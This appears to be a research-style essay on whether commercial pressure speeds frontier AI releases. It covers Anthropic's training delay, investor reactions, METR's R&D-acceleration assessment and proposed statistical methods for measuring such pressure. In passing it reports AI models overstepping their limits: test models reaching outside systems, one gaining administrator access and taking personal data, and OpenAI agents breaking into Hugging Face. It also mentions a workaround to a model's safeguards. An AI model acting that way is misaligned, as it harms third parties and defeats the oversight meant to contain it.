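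The prospectus makes the stated reason look less selfless too. Stolen weights would give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable product for free, so a company interested only in profit might also wait six weeks to protect its weights. The alignment work and the suspended releases are better evidence of caution because their commercial benefit is less direct.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. A month later, Anthropic took steps that went further than its own safety policy required, without making them conditional on its rivals. But his conclusion still fits Anthropic's broader plan, because a 14-day wait slows its work on using AI to build better AI without ending it. The prospectus described this work as the core of the plan and warned that Anthropic would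 lose to competitors if the work failed.

### How investors and customers reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* says the company's value rose by about $190 billion. If investors wanted Anthropic to release models as fast as possible, the shares should have fallen.

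Financial economists would test this with an event study. They use a share's usual relation to the market to estimate how much it would have moved without the news, then subtract that from the actual movement. The remainder counts as a reaction only if it is large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to establish how large those swings are. If their typical daily swing were 10% (an invented figure), a movement of 15.9% or more in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in nine.

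The previous days suggest that large swings were normal:

| Point | Price | Change from the point above |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 19 November | $83.00 | – |
| Lowest price, 25 November | $73.85 | −11% |
| Close, 27 November | $91.88 | +24% |
| Opening price, 30 November | $96.71 | +5% |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | +10% |

The shares had therefore risen 24% from their low before anyone read Amodei's essay. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that on 30 November the shares gained at least 10% for the second trading day in a row.

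Other news arrived on the same day. MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy them. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reported an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's automated summary classed the index addition and the revenue estimate as good for the shares and the delay as bad. Rumours also circulated that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, though Nolan reported that some experts had dismissed them.

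Nolan reported a rise of roughly 7% when the market opened, and the opening price above implies 5%, so only between a third and a half of the day's gain had appeared when investors could first trade on the essay. Investors usually react to a clear announcement within minutes, so the rest of the gain more likely came from something else, such as funds buying ahead of the index change. Investors could also have learned of the delay from the prospectus five weeks earlier. At most, the price suggests that they did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. It doesn't show that they rewarded Anthropic for waiting.

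A rise on one day also wouldn't show that investors never press for speed. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter 14-day wait to investors' demands for quick releases. But UNN offers no evidence for this, and pressure from competitors could explain the short wait even if no investor asked for speed. A law would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so a long wait would put it at much less of a disadvantage than if it waited alone.

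Investors have little direct control over Anthropic because, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special share leaves the founders largely in charge. The stronger pressure may come from the company's spending plans. By his count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The $81 billion from its share sale brings its funds to little more than a quarter of those commitments, and customers or further investors must supply the rest. Anthropic can easily afford to wait six weeks, but its commitments would make it much harder to stop for a year.

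Customers are a more immediate source of pressure, because they can change supplier at any time. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, late releases did not cause the slowdown, which followed a run of frequent ones. Customers seem to punish a company for having a worse model, which gives it a reason to hurry only when hurrying produces a better one.

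In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported on 24 November that staff at both companies who understood the risks feared executives would put profit before safety. Their fear was about a decision executives had not yet made, so it isn't evidence that any earlier launch was rushed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even at a cost.

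Mills's sources also said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff were debating whether to release such models at all. This counts against the claim that companies now release models almost immediately after training. The wait between building a frontier model and selling it seems to have been growing at both companies in late 2026.

### Why the reason for a pause matters

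A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure, because a company that cared only about profit might pause too. After a public failure, regulators are watching and customers are nervous, which raises the expected cost of another failure. In the two-firm race, caution became the profitable choice when that cost was high enough. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a bad enough failure can lead it to stop training, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a bad test result can lead it to cancel a launch. Neither example shows what OpenAI would do if it only suspected a problem.

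A pause without an incident is stronger evidence if the company gives something up by pausing. Anthropic's November decision partly qualifies. No particular event forced it, but it followed a year of incidents. The Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models reached outside computer systems during tests because a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained personal data.

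Anthropic was also under pressure to look careful. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters the day its shares were listed, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

Anthropic was also at less risk than usual of being overtaken while it waited. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and argued that Chinese companies were falling behind. In the race models, caution is easiest for a company when this risk is low, so the decision isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival about to pass it.

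Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos is a better test. It lasted nearly three times as long as the November delay, began before the summer's break-ins, and applied to a finished model that customers would have paid for. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a close competitor, to the general public midway through the hold, and Anthropic still waited until June.

Amodei argues that competition can itself reward this kind of restraint. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is drawing on his own experience as a recruiter, and he accepts that commercial competition pushes strongly against restraint. But the mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and many researchers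 care about safety. If he is right, moving more than 100 people to safety work while the whole industry watches would help Anthropic hire as well as make its models safer.

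## How could commercial pressure be separated from the other causes?

Reporting on a single launch can show that a company moved a date, but not how much of the change in pace since 2023 came from commercial pressure. Several other things changed in the same years, and most would also shorten the gaps between releases. The causes can be told apart partly by their effect on capability jumps and partly by which companies they affect.

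| Explanation | Release intervals | Capability jumps | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | shorter, if the company trains models of the same size sooner | larger, if it trains bigger models instead | companies speed up soon after they get new chips |
| Repeated post-training of one base model | shorter | smaller, until a new base arrives | several releases share a base |
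| AI doing part of the research | shorter or unchanged | larger or unchanged | the capability rate keeps rising at companies with the best internal models |
| More companies | shorter for the field, unchanged for each company | smaller between the field's records | no single company improves faster |
| Finer version naming | shorter | smaller | the capability rate stays the same |
| Commercial pressure to release sooner | shorter once for each cut in the wait | unchanged if the model was finished, smaller if the company stopped training early | less time between the end of training and release |

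Computing power has grown throughout the period, so it can explain a change of pace only if it grew faster than before or companies used it differently. A one-time increase should produce one large jump and then a return to the old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that the high scores of Anthropic's Mythos came from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

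OpenAI attributes its faster releases in 2025 to repeated post-training. Outsiders could easily check this explanation if companies disclosed which base model each release used, but they usually don't.

### AI that helps to build AI

Mollick (2026) argued in a post of 19 June that if AI can improve itself even slightly, we should see companies ship models and products more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not elsewhere. SwiftAlerts counted releases and found broadly the same pattern. As a possible mechanism, it describes how Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, a programming tool, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, so each release helps to produce the one after it. SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

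AI that speeds up research would lead to faster releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, but so would commercial pressure, because the two companies are each other's closest rivals. The rate at which capabilities improve is more informative than the pace of releases, because pressure to launch early can't keep raising it for long, while AI that speeds up research can.

Release dates have already proved a poor guide to why the pace of releases changes. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (February 2026) took the 49 days between two versions of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, as a sign of self-improvement, and suggested that updates might soon come within a month of each other. After one gap of 28 days, the gaps between OpenAI's releases lengthened again. But the later gaps include safety pauses, a cancelled model and a government request, so they don't show that AI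 had stopped speeding up the research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have their own measures of AI's role in AI development. Claude is "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's index, which Tech Trenches cites. OpenAI's index measures how well a model can help build its successor, and GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety. These indexes measure how much of the work models do or could do, not how much sooner a better model arrives.

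METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

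If the pace doubled and the causes add up, everything other than AI would have raised it by only a fifth. Commercial pressure could then have done little to speed up Anthropic's research by routes other than AI. But the doubling is uncertain, and AI's 80% share of it is much less certain still. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. He adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's caveats, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make what followed look faster.

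Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the company's overall speed-up. METR gave these answers little weight, and had already pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. One person's faster coding may also save the company no time if the project is waiting for a training run.

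Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was close to METR's, though its public wording suggested a larger gap. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

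Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

Even a perfect measurement of research speed wouldn't explain release dates. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those finished training between July and October. Anthropic's research could therefore speed up while its customers waited longer for new models.

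### Causes that competition produces

Holding the other causes constant isolates commercial pressure only if competition doesn't affect them. But companies buy chips partly because their rivals do, and investors fund those purchases partly because they fear backing the loser. Companies also have more reason to hand research to AI if a rival is already doing so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten years of competition shorten the average release interval by 20 days. Chips that companies bought to keep up with each other account for 12 of those days, and shorter waits after training account for the other 8. Researchers who compared companies with equal computing power would attribute only the 8 days to competition. They would miss the other 12, although the companies would not have bought those chips without competition.

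Whether to hold computing power constant depends on the time span being studied. A company can't build a data centre in the three weeks after a rival's launch, so its computing power affects the next release date separately from the rival's launch, and a researcher should adjust for it. Over several years, one of the ways competition affects release dates is by leading companies to buy more chips, so adjusting for computing power hides part of the effect.

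The number of companies causes a similar problem. New entrants shorten the gaps between releases across the field even if no company speeds up, and they can also make the existing companies hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding companies makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given level of research effort doesn't grow with their number. Counting each company's releases separately removes the effect of simply having more companies, but still shows whether existing ones release faster.

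Two causes can also strengthen each other, in which case no single percentage describes the contribution of either. The same paper models companies that race because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In one version of the model, removing the commercial contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between a race and a common limit on research. Its share averaged over both orders of removal is 65%, so removing it second must close less than 40%. These figures come from an illustrative model of catastrophe risk, not from release dates, but a claim that "competition explains 65% of the speed-up" would likewise hide how much the share depends on the order of removal.

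### Forces that slow releases

Some factors lengthen the gaps between releases and can hide the effect of commercial pressure. The US government became one of these factors in June 2026, and it affected two models in different ways.

After Claude Fable 5 was released, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it suspended access for everyone. Amazon's discovery of a way around the model's safeguards reportedly triggered the order, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales, but the order didn't change Fable 5's release date. It could still have delayed a later model if the staff who fixed the problem would otherwise have worked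 on that model.

Before GPT-5.6 was released, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this a first for an American AI company. The preview began with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one.

The 13 days between preview and general release are probably an upper limit on the delay the request caused. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI already thought it might have to stagger the release, though it hadn't expected such strict limits. Officials also denied ordering anything. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. But in Axios' *Trump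 administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing.

In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A company that expects such tests can start them early enough to avoid delaying a release, so any delay should be longest for the first models affected.

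A company might also choose a restricted preview without being asked. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice for a developer whose new model could help both attackers and defenders. In its analysis, the benefit of giving defenders a head start depends on how much more capable the new model is than the one attackers can already use, not on its absolute capability. Large capability jumps would then come with longer waits, even if commercial pressure and regulation stayed the same.

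Audit laws may slow releases less than their critics fear. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. These audits take staff time, but a launch doesn't have to wait for one. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with a new model, which could delay a launch if the report isn't ready. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken that law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a report, in which case the requirement didn't delay the launch.

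Shortages of computing power also slow releases. A company needs chips both to train a new model and to serve it, and chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. OpenAI planned to limit the fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol to some customers until it had more capacity. A company with many customers may therefore have both the strongest commercial reason to release a model and the fewest spare chips for it.

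### A release-hazard model

A hazard model can include all these influences at once. It estimates the chance that a company releases a model today, given that it hasn't done so since its last release. Medical researchers use models of this kind to study how long patients survive. For AI releases, it could take this form:

chance of a release today = b(t) × e^(β₁L + β₂S + β₃C + β₄R)

| Term | Meaning | What its coefficient would mean |
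|---|---|---|
| t | days since the company's last release | – |
| b(t) | the chance on day t when L, S, C and R are all zero | – |
| L | how many ECI points the best rival is ahead, or 0 if none is | β₁ above 0: companies release sooner when they are behind |
| S | safety staff as a share of all staff, in percentage points above or below its starting level | β₂ below 0: a smaller share goes with earlier releases |
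| C | the number of times the company's computing power has doubled | β₃ above 0: more computing power goes with earlier releases |
| R | 1 while a government limit applies to the next model, otherwise 0 | β₄ below 0: the limit delays releases |

A one-unit rise in a term multiplies the daily chance by e raised to that term's coefficient. If β₁ is 0.10, each point of a rival's lead multiplies the chance by 1.105, an increase of about 11%.

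All the numbers in this example are invented. On day 50, b(t) is 2%. The coefficients are 0.10 for a rival's lead, −0.05 for safety staff, 0.20 for computing power and −1.50 for a government limit. The company's safety share is 2 points above its starting level, and its computing power has doubled once. With no rival ahead and no limit, the exponent is −0.10 + 0.20 = 0.10, so the chance is 2% × e^0.10 = 2.2%. The other cases follow in the same way:

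| | No rival ahead | Rival 4 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **No government limit** | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| **Government limit** | 0.5% | 0.7% |

If the chance of release stayed at 2.2% a day, the company would take another 45 days on average to release its model. At 3.3%, it would take 30 days. In this example, a rival's 4-point lead brings the release forward by about 15 days.

In practice, b(t) should be near zero just after a release and rise later, because the gaps between record-setting models are more regular than they would be if the chance of a release were constant.

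The safety coefficient, β₂, would be positive if extra safety staff mainly finish the tests sooner, and negative if they mainly add tests or object to launches. Critics of safety cuts predict a negative β₂. The staff share should date from before the gap begins, because a rushed launch can also make safety staff leave.

If a government limit makes release impossible, the chance of release is zero, and the researcher should leave those days out of the count. A coefficient for the limit, β₄, makes sense only if the company could have refused the limit, as the White House says OpenAI could have. With so few cases, any estimate of β₄ would be little more than a guess.

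The coefficient on a rival's lead, β₁, is the hardest to interpret. A new training method might give one company a lead and, once the others learn it, help them release sooner too. β₁ would then be positive even without commercial pressure. A failed training run would lower β₁, because it leaves a company behind and also delays its next release. Since L is zero for the leader, the model also misses any pressure on a leader that a rival is about to overtake. Adding the leader's distance from the second-placed company would partly fix that.

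To find out whether pressure causes earlier releases, a researcher needs something that changes the pressure on a company without changing its technology.

### Before and after a rival's surprise launch

A rival's unexpected launch could do this. The researcher would compare release dates, or estimates of b(t), before and after it.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is an obvious candidate. It was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and DeepSeek also sold access to it at far lower prices than those of other frontier models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, so investors at least were surprised.

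OpenAI announced o3-mini on 20 December, saying it expected to launch the model around the end of January, and launched it on schedule on 31 January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes the launch as a response to R1. A comparison that treated it that way would have found a speed-up that didn't happen. After R1 came out, Altman posted that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but he didn't say which ones or by how much.

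R1's launch can appear to have slowed OpenAI down or sped it up, depending on which gap between releases the researcher uses. On the list of record-setting models, the OpenAI gap that contains the launch lasted 120 days, compared with 96 days for the gap before it and 55 for the one after.

R1 increased the commercial pressure on rivals, but DeepSeek also published its methods along with the model, so rivals could learn from them. Any speed-up afterwards could come from the pressure or from DeepSeek's research.

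Gemini 3 is a cleaner case in that respect, because Google kept the model's weights and most of its methods private. OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025. But xAI and Anthropic also released models within a week of Gemini 3, so its effect is hard to isolate. If OpenAI expected Gemini 3, it might also have started to hurry in October, which would make the "before" period misleading as a baseline.

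A third candidate, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Unlike R1, it competed on capability as well as price. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, and the pauses that followed would be impossible to separate from any reaction to Kimi.

Studying more launches would help, because the chance events around each one would partly cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 frontier releases from five companies, with dates and sources. The paper studies share prices rather than release timing, but its list would be a good starting point. Share prices could also help identify which launches were a surprise.

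### Companies more and less exposed to the same launch

Cheaper chips and new methods affect many companies at once. A researcher can remove much of their influence by comparing companies that a launch threatened to different degrees:

effect = (change at the exposed company) − (change at the less exposed company)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The researcher has to measure exposure before the launch, for example as the share of revenue from customers who could easily switch to the new model. Gemini 3 probably threatened OpenAI, which has a huge consumer business, more than Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses.

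Public release dates allow a crude version of this comparison. OpenAI took 97 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then 29 days to get to GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 came out during the second gap. Anthropic's gap between releases went from 55 days to 56 around the same time. The estimated effect of Gemini 3 on OpenAI's gap is therefore (29 − 97) − (56 − 55) = −69 days, which is much larger than the reported change to GPT-5.2's launch date of at most 20 days.

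Counting only models that beat OpenAI's previous best on the ECI removes GPT-5.1 and changes OpenAI's two gaps to 61 and 65 days. The estimate becomes (65 − 61) − (56 − 55) = +3 days, so the effect disappears. One pair of gaps is far too little data for this method.

It also relies on the assumption that the companies would have followed parallel trends without the launch. This is doubtful because Anthropic's gaps had been shrinking faster than OpenAI's since 2024. Also, no frontier company is unexposed to the launch. If Gemini 3 made OpenAI hurry, Anthropic might then hurry because of OpenAI, and subtracting Anthropic's change would remove part of the effect.

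Adding companies to the comparison helps only a little. With one exposed company and four others, the exposed company would show the largest speed-up one time in five by chance, so no single launch could give a convincing result, however large the difference.

### Planned and actual dates in one company

The most direct method is to follow a company's internal launch plan. Each time someone changes the launch date, the researcher records the old date, the new date and what had just happened. Dates should move earlier after rivals launch if commercial pressure matters, and later after bad safety results if a release depends on passing safety tests.

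Comparing a model's release date with the company's own plan avoids the main weakness of the other two methods, because the plan shows when the model would otherwise have come out. OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule, and reporting suggests that it moved GPT-5.2's launch forward. Anthropic also changed its schedule when it delayed pretraining from November to January, though that affected the start of training rather than a release date.

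Planned release dates are an imperfect baseline for measuring commercial pressure. To make teams work faster, managers may set dates they know are too early, so projects slip even when nothing goes wrong. A plan may also already reflect the pressure. If a company schedules a launch for March because it expects a rival to launch in April, the date never moves and the researcher finds no effect. Comparing planned and actual dates therefore measures reactions to news but misses the constant pressure that shapes the plan from the start.

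Dropping cancelled models from the data makes the safety gate look weaker than it is, because these are the cases in which it had the most effect. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had a planned release date but was never released. A hazard model can keep such models in the data as launches that had not happened by the time the company cancelled them.

No published study seems to have used any of these methods to estimate how much commercial pressure changes frontier release dates. The closest is *Racing to Release* (2026), which examines models that people build from existing ones and share on Hugging Face. It found that models facing more competition from similar ones received less recognition from users. This finding is about the reward developers get and doesn't show whether competition led anyone to release earlier. Hobbyists can also publish modified models without the testing or investment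 that a frontier release needs.

### The missing records

Five records for each model would settle most of the argument, and companies probably have all of them already:

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Date training ended | whether finished models wait less than they used to | GPT-4's pretraining; the months for three of Anthropic's unreleased models |
| Date testers got access | how long the safety testing window was | some of METR's access to OpenAI's models |
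| Tests planned and completed | whether the company dropped tests to save time | completed tests in system cards, but rarely the original plan |
| Safety headcount, by date | whether staffing changes came before or after faster releases | former employees' estimates and occasional company figures |
| Original launch date and each change | whether rivals or test results moved the release | a few announcements and leaks |

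In the first record, a company should give the end dates of both pretraining and post-training, because these dates can be months apart, as they were for GPT-4.

Outside testers aren't a reliable source of access dates, because a company can stop inviting them. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

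California could add the training and access dates to the transparency reports that SB 53 already requires. The auditors that Illinois requires could compare the test plan with the tests the company finished, and check headcount against payroll. Launch plans are more sensitive because a rival could use them to time its own release, but they become much less useful to rivals once the model is out.

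The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check those plans. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators. Even with this access, the public won't learn the full findings if the company can redact them, as METR's assessment showed. But auditors could publish the number of days between the end of training and release, or between the planned and actual release dates. These figures don't reveal how a model works, so publishing them a few months after each launch wouldn't give rivals the technical details that Anthropic wanted to protect.
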